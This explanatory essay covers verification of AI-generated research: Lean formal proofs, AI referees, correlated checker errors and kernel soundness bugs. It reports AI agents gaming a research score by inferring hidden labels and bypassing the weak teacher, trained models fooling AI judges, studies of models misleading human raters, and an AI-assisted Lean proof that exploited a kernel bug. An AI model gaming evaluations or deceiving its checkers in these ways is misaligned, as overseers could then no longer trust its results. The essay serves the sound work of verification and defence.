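# How to check AI-generated research in mathematics, theoretical physics and philosophy

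## Why some research cannot be checked against an experiment

AI systems now write research papers in mathematics, theoretical physics and philosophy. A result in these fields is usually an argument, and people have to check it by examining the reasoning, because no experiment will expose a mistake quickly, if ever. Journals and seminars have always faced this problem, but AI makes it more pressing because it can produce arguments much faster than people can read them.

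In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) give an example from Purdue University. They gave groups of commercial AI agents a field to work in and access to the literature, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced material for 45 theory papers, 22 of them complete drafts. In one draft, the agents argue that a heat bath has to grow only as N^(3/2) with the size N of a certain kind of physical system, where earlier work had shown N² to be enough. This is a claim about what follows from stated assumptions, so a measurement cannot settle it. The two researchers estimated that a full review would take one person more than seven months, allowing three working days for each paper and for each of eight experimental proposals. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they do not know how much of the rest is sound. OpenAI released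 far more papers in October 2026, 722 in mathematics, which the company's mathematical advisers called "The beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*.

The Purdue researchers lack ground truth, an answer known independently of the work that someone could use to mark the work right or wrong. Without it, they depend on oversight, the ways in which people judge and correct what an AI system produces. Oversight is scalable if it still works when the overseers have less knowledge than the system.

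### Machine checking, expert reading and open dispute

Mathematics comes closest to having an instant experiment, because a program can check some proofs. A written proof is an argument in ordinary language and symbols, meant for human readers. A formal proof states the argument in a computer language, in enough detail for a program called a proof checker to test every step against fixed rules of logic. Most AI-generated formal proofs use Lean, which is both a language and a checker. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) calls formal theorem proving the purest case of research with a built-in verifier, because the checker is deterministic and its verdict does not depend on an AI model's judgment.

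If a machine-checked proof rests on no unproved assumptions, we can know it is valid without reading it. But someone still has to read the formal statement, the theorem as encoded in the formal language, to check whether it matches what the paper claims. Gusev and Bernal Neira had not yet compared the two for their own machine-checked results when they published.

Their runs also show that a checking program is reliable only if its rules are correct. The agents had built their own checker for a class of optimisation problems and reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test cases. A later audit, also by agents, found that the checker had accepted steps it should have rejected. After repairs and a fresh run, the number of certified bounds fell to 203. Nobody showed that any of the withdrawn bounds were false, but their justifications were invalid, which in a theoretical field is enough to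 make a result wrong as it stands.

Most theoretical work is never run through a proof checker. A written proof or a physics derivation needs an expert to follow it line by line, or an AI referee, which is a model asked to find errors in the work or score it. Specialists mostly agree on what counts as an error, such as a step that does not follow or a forgotten case, but errors are hard to find. Referees spent years on the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, and could not certify it. A machine check came later.

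The physicist Matthew Schwartz supervised Anthropic's model Claude through a research calculation that ran to more than 110 drafts in two weeks. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz (2026) observes that problems in theoretical physics depend less on formal proof search than mathematical problems do, and more on physical intuition and choosing the right approximations. A reader can confirm every line of algebra in a theoretical physics paper and still miss that an approximation does not apply.

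Philosophy is even harder to check, and so is any physical theory that current instruments cannot test. Two philosophers may accept every inference in an argument and still disagree about whether a premise is plausible or whether a proposed counterexample works. They also disagree about what would settle the question, so reading the argument more carefully may not lead them to agree.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK's AI Security Institute, has useful terms for these differences. A crisp task has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people can recognise a bus in a photograph even if they cannot say exactly how. Others are hard to supervise, which means that human judgement of the output is systematically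 flawed. The paper counts proving a mathematical result as crisp, which is right for a formal proof but less accurate for a written proof of two hundred pages.

The table sets the kinds of work side by side, with an experimental science for comparison. The times are rough.

| Kind of work | Speed of feedback | Who can judge | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental science | Days to years | Anyone able to repeat the experiment | A prediction that measurements contradict |
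| Formal proof | Minutes to days | The proof checker, for the steps; a person, for the formal statement | A step the checker rejects, or a statement that does not match the claim |
| Written proof | Weeks to years | A few specialists | A gap, a missing case, a counterexample |
| Calculation in theoretical physics | Weeks to years | Specialists, with help from independent computation | A slip in the algebra, or an approximation used where it fails |
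| Physical theory beyond present experiments | Decades, perhaps never | Specialists who disagree about standards | An inconsistency; beyond that, specialists dispute it |
| Philosophical argument | No fixed point | Other philosophers, who often disagree | An invalid inference; whether a premise is false is usually part of the dispute |

### What happens to errors that nobody catches

An undetected mistake most obviously harms the people who rely on the result. In most sciences the harm is temporary, because later work exposes the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves needed. The belief was widespread and poorly supported, and physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. The field recovered even though individual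 physicists had judged the evidence badly. This process works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended, where the first sign of a mistake might be the release of a dangerous system. A false lemma in pure mathematics does less harm, but it can stay in the literature for a long time while other people build on it.

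The other problem arises in training. Developers commonly improve a model by having a human or automated judge score its outputs, then adjusting the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This makes the model more accurate if the judge can recognise correct work. But when the judge misses an error, the flawed output gets the same score as a sound one, and training does nothing to remove the flaw. The remaining errors are therefore mostly those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

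Suppose a model makes 200 errors. Half are easy errors, which the judge catches 90% of the time, and half are hard errors, which the judge catches 10% of the time. The judge catches 100 in total, or 50%. If training then removes exactly those 100, 10 easy errors and 90 hard ones remain. If the judge's habits stay the same, the judge will catch about 18 of them, so the share caught falls from 50% to about 18% even though the work has half as many errors. The effect is worse if training also rewards the model for being persuasive.

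*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes AI judges being fooled by the models they were used to train. The researchers treated one large model's scores as correct, trained smaller models to imitate its scoring, and then used these smaller judges to train further models. When the judges scored answers without reasoning first, most of the trained models eventually earned the highest possible mark, 9, from the judge used in training, while their marks from the large model fell. Larger judges delayed this divergence but did not prevent it. Judges that reasoned before scoring appeared to solve the problem. Only by reading the answers did the researchers find that the large model and, on a separate benchmark, GPT-4.1 were giving high marks to a trained model's bad answers. The tasks were everyday instructions rather than research,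 so the rates will not carry over to research.

Even without training, a model can produce a flawed proof that an AI grader judges largely or completely correct. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports this in competition mathematics, where a model repeatedly revises a written proof in response to the grader's comments. The suspected cause is the revision process itself, which continues until the grader raises no more objections.

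The evidence that human judges have the same problem is weaker than its fame suggests. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people judge a model's answers, with three to ten minutes for each, before and after the model was trained on a proxy for human approval. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 points on questions about long stories and 18.3 points on programming. A later critique on ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code had cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 86 to 88% of cases, and that the automated judge never saw the story. When the critics repaired one of the three set-ups and used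 a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the effect disappeared. They did not repeat the human trials, and they accept the general point that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead.

So the 2024 figures provide little evidence about ordinary training, but they may be relevant to hard research. The faulty set-up in effect used a judge who lacked the information needed to tell right from wrong, and a referee who cannot follow a proof is in much the same position.

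### Research with a score, and research without one

Some research does come with ground truth. In 2026 Anthropic gave a team of nine AI agents an open problem in machine learning, weak-to-strong supervision: how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered",

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (score of a student trained on true answers − weak teacher's score),

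computed on questions kept out of training. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the weak teaching cost nothing. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, report that two of the authors spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

The agents also gamed the score. An agent could change a single answer, resubmit, and work out the correct label from the change in its PGR. On coding problems, the agents ran the programs to see which ones worked, which bypassed the weak teacher. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they patched them, the agents found new ones. The researchers could still check the results because they had more correct answers to test against. They tried two of the agents' ideas on new datasets, where one worked on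 both mathematics and code and the other failed on code. One idea was also tried at production scale and gained half a point, which was within the noise.

Neither a written proof nor an argument about personal identity has a held-out test set. Repeating the exercise in those fields would produce an equivalent of the 0.97 without the tests needed to judge its significance. Anthropic's team expects the problem to reach scored research too, because it thinks that if developers optimise only for outcomes, ideas that people find hard to verify will eventually appear.

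Even where research can be checked, existing AI systems often don't provide what a reviewer needs. Ding and colleagues examined 24 runnable systems for automated research, mostly in computing, and recorded what outsiders could inspect in each. Code was available for 83%, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% reported any method for checking that a result was new. Ding and colleagues call this the verification gap. Their figures are approximate, because a second reader agreed less often with how they classified novelty checks than with how they classified released files. Checking is also easier in computing than in fields where there is no program to rerun.

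*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the trouble now extends to measuring the models. A benchmark, the standard test of a model, needs questions that the model might fail and an answer key that someone trusts. In five years, mathematical benchmarks went from school arithmetic to research problems that take experts days, and each generation lasted less time than the one before. The paper uses the term "post-comprehension regime" for a situation in which at least one of four things is true: people cannot reliably write questions hard enough for the best models, they cannot verify a proposed reference answer, they cannot assess a complete answer as a whole, or they cannot tell a difficult question from an ambiguous one.

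The paper proposes asking people to check specific errors instead of whole proofs. A reader who can't confirm that a fifty-page proof is valid may still be able to confirm that a given counterexample refutes the lemma on page twelve. The paper calls such an object a witness, meaning that it certifies an error and a person can check it against a short excerpt. An answer passes if no rival model produces a witness that the human verifier upholds within a fixed limit on effort. An answer that passes may still be wrong, because other critics or a higher limit might have exposed an error. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a less capable judge, also relies on a specific flaw being easier to check than a whole argument.

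Marro and colleagues tried the scheme on eight models and 44 branches of mathematics. Automated judges settled most of the disputes unanimously and passed only 61 claims to people in the main run. Replacing the human adjudicators with weak models produced nearly the same rankings, which suggests that judging a specific objection is easier than answering the question. The human adjudicators held master's degrees or doctorates, could use any tool and could skip questions outside their competence, and the labelling took them about 90 hours, so the experiment does not show that mathematics has entered the post-comprehension regime. The shortage at Purdue was also mainly one of time, although Gusev and Bernal Neira allow that for some results it may be one of ability. More reviewers would help with a shortage of time but not with a proof that no reviewer can follow.

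The scheme is harder to apply outside mathematics. The paper leaves open whether it could work for ethical reasoning, and warns against using it where errors have no witnesses, meaning evidence that can be checked to confirm the error. A philosopher's objection to a premise is usually not a witness, because deciding whether the objection succeeds takes another philosophical judgement of the same kind.

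## Fixing the claim and working out what a passed check is worth

AI-generated results in mathematics often arrive as a formal proof, a paper and an announcement, and the claim may differ between them. Before checking anything, a reviewer has to write down which claim they are checking.

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results found by an internal version of its model Astra, each with a written proof and a Lean proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists three in geometry and coding theory: tighter limits on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions, tighter limits on the size of error-correcting codes, and a proof of Ehrhart's conjecture about the volume of certain convex bodies. Two are in algebra: a non-sofic group, which simpler groups cannot approximate in a particular sense, and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture about when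 an associated algebra determines a group. Three are about computation: lower bounds on the work needed to compute the permanent of a matrix, a theorem about quantum games played many times in parallel, and a proof that the closest vector problem is hard to solve even approximately. The other two are in combinatorics and concern Ramsey numbers and extremal graphs.

For each result, a reviewer has three claims to compare. The formal statement is the claim Lean has checked. The theorem in the paper is the chapter's claim in ordinary mathematical language. The advertised achievement is the public claim in the announcement, for example that the result settles a problem on which nobody had made progress.

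The formal statement and the theorem can differ even after people have carefully compared them, definition by definition. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 formal statements that people had written and reviewed by hand. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them. For another seven, the audits showed that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which its theorem was false.

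The August dispute was about how OpenAI had advertised its results. It had announced that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". According to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument that the mathematician Stephen Miller and a collaborator published in 2016, and the key step for the non-sofic group combines ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. OpenAI changed its wording, but the theorems were unaffected. A reviewer asked whether these results hold up would therefore need to assess their truth and novelty separately.

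### Who checked which part

According to OpenAI, the model found the arguments, people worked with it to write them up, and it then translated them into Lean. The repository holding the Lean proofs is labelled "agent-reviewed". Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, take this to mean that no human specialist had checked whether the formal statements match the papers, though they allow that someone may have done so without recording it. The check would have required little reading, since they measured only 55.6 KB of statements against 20.6 MB of proofs. But it would have been hard, because the statements rely on 218 definitions written for the purpose instead of definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts review.

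| Part of the August release | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|
| Steps of the formal proofs | Lean |
| Formal statements | AI agents, according to the repository's label |
| Written proofs | Reviewers of individual chapters, to differing depths |
| Novelty and credit | Mathematicians in each field, after publication |

Without such a record, it is easy to count one check twice. The AI result on quantum games extends a 2016 theorem by Henry Yuen, whose first reaction appears in thezvi's post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Yuen said the proof would take time to digest, and he presumed it was correct because there was supposedly a Lean formalisation, so his reaction was not independent evidence that the proof was correct.

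*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) includes a template that prevents much of this. The auditor restates the exact claim, lists the decisive steps they checked, notes any details they had to supply, and separates the outside results they verified from those the paper only cites. The record should also include the manuscript version, the reviewer's expertise and any use of AI in the review.

Kallel and El Louadi propose that published results carry a level of assurance. At the lowest level, a program has checked the proof. At the next, the formal statements are also in separate files so outsiders can audit them. They place the August release at this level. A higher level requires a named expert to have audited the statement, and the highest also requires someone to have argued in print that it matches the original question. They think OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture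 in May 2026 in effect reached the highest level, because five mathematicians published their own verified version on the same day.

### Four outcomes of a review

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *Auditing an AI-Generated Mathematical Proof*, collect 23 documents on the ten August results, 18 of which assess particular chapters. They review these documents but do not reconstruct the proofs, so their main finding, that no confirmed substantive error survives in any principal result, depends on how thoroughly the reviewers worked. They also organised the reviews, wrote some of them, and used generative AI to help prepare the article. In their audit, they distinguish four outcomes.

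| Outcome | What the reviewer has found | What it means for the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed error | A step is false or does not follow, and the reviewer can show why | The proof fails as written, though the theorem may be true |
| Unresolved gap | A step lacks a justification, and the reviewer can neither supply one nor refute the step | The theorem is unproved until someone closes the gap |
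| Omitted but recoverable step | The paper skips something that the reviewer can fill in | The proof stands once someone adds the step |
| Verification incomplete | The reviewer has not followed some part to the end | Nothing yet, as far as that part is concerned |

An unresolved gap in a paper is easy to confuse with an incomplete check of it. Reporting a gap criticizes the paper, whereas reporting an incomplete check only describes how far the reviewer got. For example, a reviewer who runs out of time on a difficult step has not found a gap in it.

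A reviewer can also report an error as confirmed when it does not exist, as happened with the chapter on quantum games. Its proof selects rounds of a repeated game one at a time. As long as the average chance of losing a remaining round is above a threshold δ, at least one of those rounds must have a chance of losing above δ, and the procedure selects it. In the first version of their audit, dated 3 August, Sienicki and Sienicki objected that the chapter tested the average chance of winning instead. In their counterexample, δ is 0.1 and the players win both of two rounds with probability 0.95 and otherwise lose both. The average chance of winning is 0.95, so under that test the procedure has to continue. But each round has only a 0.05 chance of being lost, so it has no round to select.

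The counterexample was sound, but the chapter never contained the faulty condition. A bar over the symbol for winning a round turned it into the symbol for losing one, and software dropped the bar when extracting the text from the PDF. The auditors guessed that a sign was missing, but they blamed the chapter. Comparing the formula with the typeset page would have caught the mistake. The auditors later withdrew the objection, and they now recommend keeping withdrawn objections on the record with the reason.

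The final verdict on the chapter about Ehrhart's conjecture was "verification incomplete", because reviewers had only partly reconstructed some of its analysis. This verdict concerns the written proof, so it does not conflict with Lean's acceptance of the formal one. Another mathematician has since written a paper about the bodies that attain the maximum volume, which the audit classifies as complementary work. Such work need not verify the original argument.

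### How deep to check

Reviewers can't check every result in the same depth, so they should put more effort into results that other work depends on. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that some papers in OpenAI's larger release of October 2026 rely on other unverified manuscripts. If a theorem needs five earlier results, each with a 90% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A lemma that many papers use may therefore deserve a line-by-line check before a more famous theorem that nothing else depends on.

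Practical consequences matter too, because the closest vector problem underlies some of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The formal statement of OpenAI's result uses its own definitions of a Turing machine and of NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Kallel and El Louadi argue that specialists should review the definitions behind a claim like this before anyone accepts it because of a machine-checked proof.

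### What one pass is worth

The value of a pass depends on how often the check passes right results and how often it passes wrong ones. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that a result has a 70% chance of being right before the check, and that the check passes 90% of right results and 20% of wrong ones. Among 1,000 such results, 700 are right and 630 of those pass. The other 300 are wrong, and 60 of those pass too. These 60 are false passes, wrong results that the check lets through. The chance that a result is right, given that it passed, is

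(0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.63 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 91%.

If a second check has the same rates as the first but its mistakes are independent, it passes 567 of the 630 right results and 12 of the 60 wrong ones. The chance that a result passing both checks is right rises to 567 ÷ 579, or about 98%. If the second check makes all the same mistakes as the first, it passes all 690 results again, and the chance stays at 91%.

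A result that fails the first check still has a 23% chance of being right, since 70 right results fail along with 240 wrong ones. A failed check is a reason to look for an error, and only finding one justifies reporting a "confirmed error".

The starting chance matters as much as the quality of the check. One estimate of it comes from First Proof, which tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions mathematicians have not yet published. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that in the October 2026 round, expert referees passed between zero and nine of the ten solutions from each of five systems, allowing for minor errors. They passed seven of GPT-6 Astra's. For a system with four passed solutions, the same check would raise the chance from 40% to 75%. Ten problems give only a rough estimate, and these all had solutions of at most twelve pages.

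Published results have also been selected. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems for the October release and chose which outputs to include. Its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems in August without success. The starting chance that a result is correct should be estimated for the results that survive this selection. If a company has already used an AI referee to choose them, running the same referee again adds little evidence.

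Each claim needs its own calculation. Lean accepting a formal proof does not change the chance that the formal statement matches the paper, or that the idea is new.

### When checkers make the same mistakes

Two AI referees usually fall somewhere between full independence and identical blind spots. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two checkers both accept a wrong claim. If they accept wrong claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their mistakes is ρ, the chance is

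p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

They measured ρ by having 15 open-weight models judge the same true and false claims. For the models' written verdicts, ρ averaged 0.25. For probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, the average ranged from 0.26 to 0.42, depending on the type of probe and on whether the two models came from the same family. The next table applies these values to the example, assuming the checkers' mistakes on correct results are correlated to the same degree.

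| Correlation between the checkers' mistakes | Right results that pass both checks (of 700) | Wrong results that pass both checks (of 300) | Chance that a result passing both is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 567 | 12 | 98% |
| 0.25 | 583 | 24 | 96% |
| 0.42 | 593 | 32 | 95% |
| 1 (same blind spots) | 630 | 60 | 91% |

The drop from 98% to 95 or 96% means two to three times as many false passes. Reviewers often try to avoid this by choosing a second model from another company. In these experiments, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between probes from 0.36 to 0.26, or from 0.42 to 0.35 with another type of probe. It made no consistent difference to how often both models accepted a false claim, because their own error rates mattered just as much. In the example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 raises the final chance only from 95.3% to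 96.0%. Halving the second checker's false passes, with the correlation at 0.25, raises it from 96.0% to 97.5%.

Errors may be more correlated when one model checks another's work than when both judge a fixed list of claims. *QED* (2026) describes a system for proving open problems that first used the same model to write and verify proofs in separate calls. The model often missed subtle flaws in its own work. Using better models may not reduce this correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and the overlap was greater among more accurate models.

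Adding more checkers soon stops helping when they tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. If the average correlation between the judges' errors is r, k judges are equivalent to k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. Here r was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The study treated the majority choice of 100 human annotators as the correct answer, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

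Some errors may be common to every available model. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 competition problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs of models. These models were solving problems rather than checking proofs, but if 5% of the 300 wrong results in the example fooled every checker, 15 would pass however many models took part. Unanimous approval could then not raise the chance that a result is correct above 98%.

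The closest evidence on proof checking comes from Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. They had three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron model judge 300 competition proofs, eight times each, and used a jury of other companies' models as the standard. One version accepted eight of the wrong proofs, or 4.5%. A second version rejected six of those eight, which cut the rate to 1.1%. If the two versions' mistakes had been independent, the rate would have fallen to about 0.6%, so the second check achieved most of the reduction expected from an independent one, although the counts are small. Adding the second check also raised the share of correct proofs rejected from 69% to 81%.

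The three versions gave the two remaining wrong proofs full marks in all 24 judgments. One proof had a minor slip, but the other claimed an optimum that a counterexample refutes. The jury also missed errors. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, both the Nemotron checkers and the jury scored the system at about 32 points out of 42, while its official score was 30. The whole difference came from two problems on which the official graders gave one point out of seven each.

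People can also make the same mistake if they work from the same faulty material. A second reader of the quantum games chapter who used the same extracted text would have seen the same false error and appeared to confirm it.

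## Checking a proof written in a formal language

When a paper says that "the proof is checked in Lean", readers tend to assume that a computer has confirmed the theorem. Lean by itself confirms less than that, and a reviewer has to establish the rest. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explains how in a post on the blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The post poses four questions about any body of Lean code, particularly code that an AI system has written:

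1. Does the formal statement match the theorem as people understand it?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it rely on a bug in the kernel, the small program inside Lean that accepts or rejects each step?

People used to write formal proofs by hand, which was slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, led by Thomas Hales, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. AI systems now produce many formal proofs by translating written mathematics into a formal language, which is called autoformalisation. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines that an AI system produced in 11 days. Nobody can read that much code, so a reviewer needs checks that work even if the code is misleading. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in Lean's manual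 (The Lean Language Reference), separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which mislead the user or exploit a bug. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group.

### Does the formal statement match the claim?

Buzzard's small example is a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The line states `n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n` for all a, b, c and n in ℕ, Lean's natural numbers. In Lean, ℕ includes 0, so the statement is false when a = b = c = 0 and n = 3. It still compiles, because Lean checks only whether a statement is well formed until someone tries to prove it. The version that Anthropic's system proved requires a, b and c to be greater than 0.

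A misformalisation is a formal statement that the checker accepts as well formed but that differs from what its author meant. The false version of Fermat's theorem would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove it, but a misformalisation that is true and easier to prove than the intended theorem can go unnoticed. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives a small example. If an author writes 3/2 without specifying the kind of number, Lean may treat it as division of natural numbers, which discards the remainder, so "3/2 = 1" can then be proved.

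The code may also correctly state a different theorem from the paper's. OpenAI's October 2026 release included 290 results with Lean code, and Buzzard counts about 38 whose code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One of the papers contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, only that it went with the paper.

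### Does the code compile?

Lean proofs consist largely of short commands called tactics, such as an instruction to simplify an expression. Compiling the code runs these commands, which assemble a complete proof in Lean's underlying logic. The kernel then checks that proof step by step. A mistake in a tactic does little harm, because the kernel should reject any faulty proof that results.

A build can succeed without including the main theorem, so the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* advises confirming that the build covers the file containing it. Compiling can also be risky because it runs any programs the code contains. Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer, but ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he saw it compile. Anthropic gave him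 temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the build succeeded.

### Does the code prove that statement?

An author can leave a step of a Lean proof unproved by writing `sorry` in its place. A later theorem that depends on the unfinished one can still look complete. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom, or unproved assumption, that a theorem depends on. A complete proof should use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Roughly, these let a proof treat equivalent statements as equal, choose an element from any non-empty collection, and treat related objects as equal once they are grouped into classes. An entry called `sorryAx` means that a proof is missing somewhere. Any other entry is an extra assumption, and the proof works only if that assumption is true.

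Listing a proof's axioms is a reliable check only if the rest of the file contains no malicious code. Lean lets programmers extend the language, so such code could change the meaning of a familiar-looking statement or record a theorem without sending it to the kernel. A tool called comparator guards against both. The reviewer writes the formal statement in a separate "challenge" file and leaves the proof blank. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it as plain data, which cannot run code. It then checks that the exported theorem matches the challenge and that the kernel accepts each step. According to the tool's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the reviewer also supplies a list of permitted axioms. The Lean Language Reference calls this procedure the gold standard.

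### Is the proof valid?

Comparator is only as reliable as the kernels it runs, and in July 2026 people found several bugs in Lean's own kernel. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release note *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), that bug did not affect people who used comparator.

A more serious one came to light on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which is about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. The disproof contained no `sorry`. It exploited an error in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, which are data types built from collections of themselves, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, a statement from which any theorem follows. The developers pushed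 a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report, according to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

Comparator did not protect against this bug when it ran only Lean's own kernel. A separately written kernel called nanoda did not share the bug, but the release note *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) warns that a single proof could exploit both the bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Kumar also demonstrated this. Two kernels with different bugs are unlikely to accept the same honest mistake, but an attacker can design a proof that both accept.

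People disagree about how likely such an attack is. Joachim Breitner works at the Lean FRO, which develops Lean. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a wager on whether, within a year, an incorrect proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI systems. Kumar's proof did not survive such scrutiny, since anyone who reviewed it, including the model Claude, could find the trick.

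The developers' main remedy is a verified checker, which comes with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Claude wrote one, called con-leche, and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that whenever con-leche accepts Lean code, everything in that code has an interpretation in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. If con-leche accepted a contradiction, set theory would therefore contain one too. This guarantee covers flaws in Lean's logic as well as programming mistakes in the checker.

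Con-leche's reliability still depends on more than set theory. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a kernel bug could in principle have let a faulty proof through. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also contain a bug. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the new version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect both versions in the same way to let a faulty proof through. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads, so speed is not an obstacle. Lean now includes a command, `lake check --paranoid`, that runs the official kernel and four others: con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean.

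| Check | What it catches | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling | Incomplete steps and honest mistakes | Imported files, and the honesty of the code |
| Axiom listing | Missing proofs and added assumptions | The honesty of the code |
| Replaying the compiled files through the kernel | Theorems recorded without a check | The kernel, and the meaning of the statement |
| Comparator | A changed statement, or tampering during the build | The challenge file, the sandbox and the kernels |
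| Independent kernels | A bug in any one kernel | That no proof exploits a bug in each of them |
| Verified checker | Programming mistakes in the checker and flaws in Lean's logic | Set theory, the compiler, and the kernel that checked the checker's own proof |

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day.

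The speed owed a great deal to Mathlib, which already contained the formal statement. The hypothesis concerns the Riemann zeta function, written ζ, whose zeros are closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Mathlib's definition covers every complex number s that meets three conditions:

- ζ(s) = 0;
- s is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, where the zeros are already known;
- s ≠ 1.

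The real part of any such s must be 1/2. The last condition is there because ζ has no value at 1, while a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this definition before anyone had a proof. To answer Buzzard's first question, reviewers needed to read only a few lines, not the 17 million that followed.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the checks that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran on the day of the release. The table gives the main ones, with times in UTC.

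| Question | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code compile? | Build all 175,187 files | No errors; finished at 16:43 |
| Does it prove the statement? | List the axioms | Only the three standard ones |
| Does it prove the statement? | Compare the theorem with a challenge file, using con-leche | Match; finished at 21:19 |
| Is the proof valid? | Replay every file through Lean's kernel | No rejections; finished at about 18:17 |
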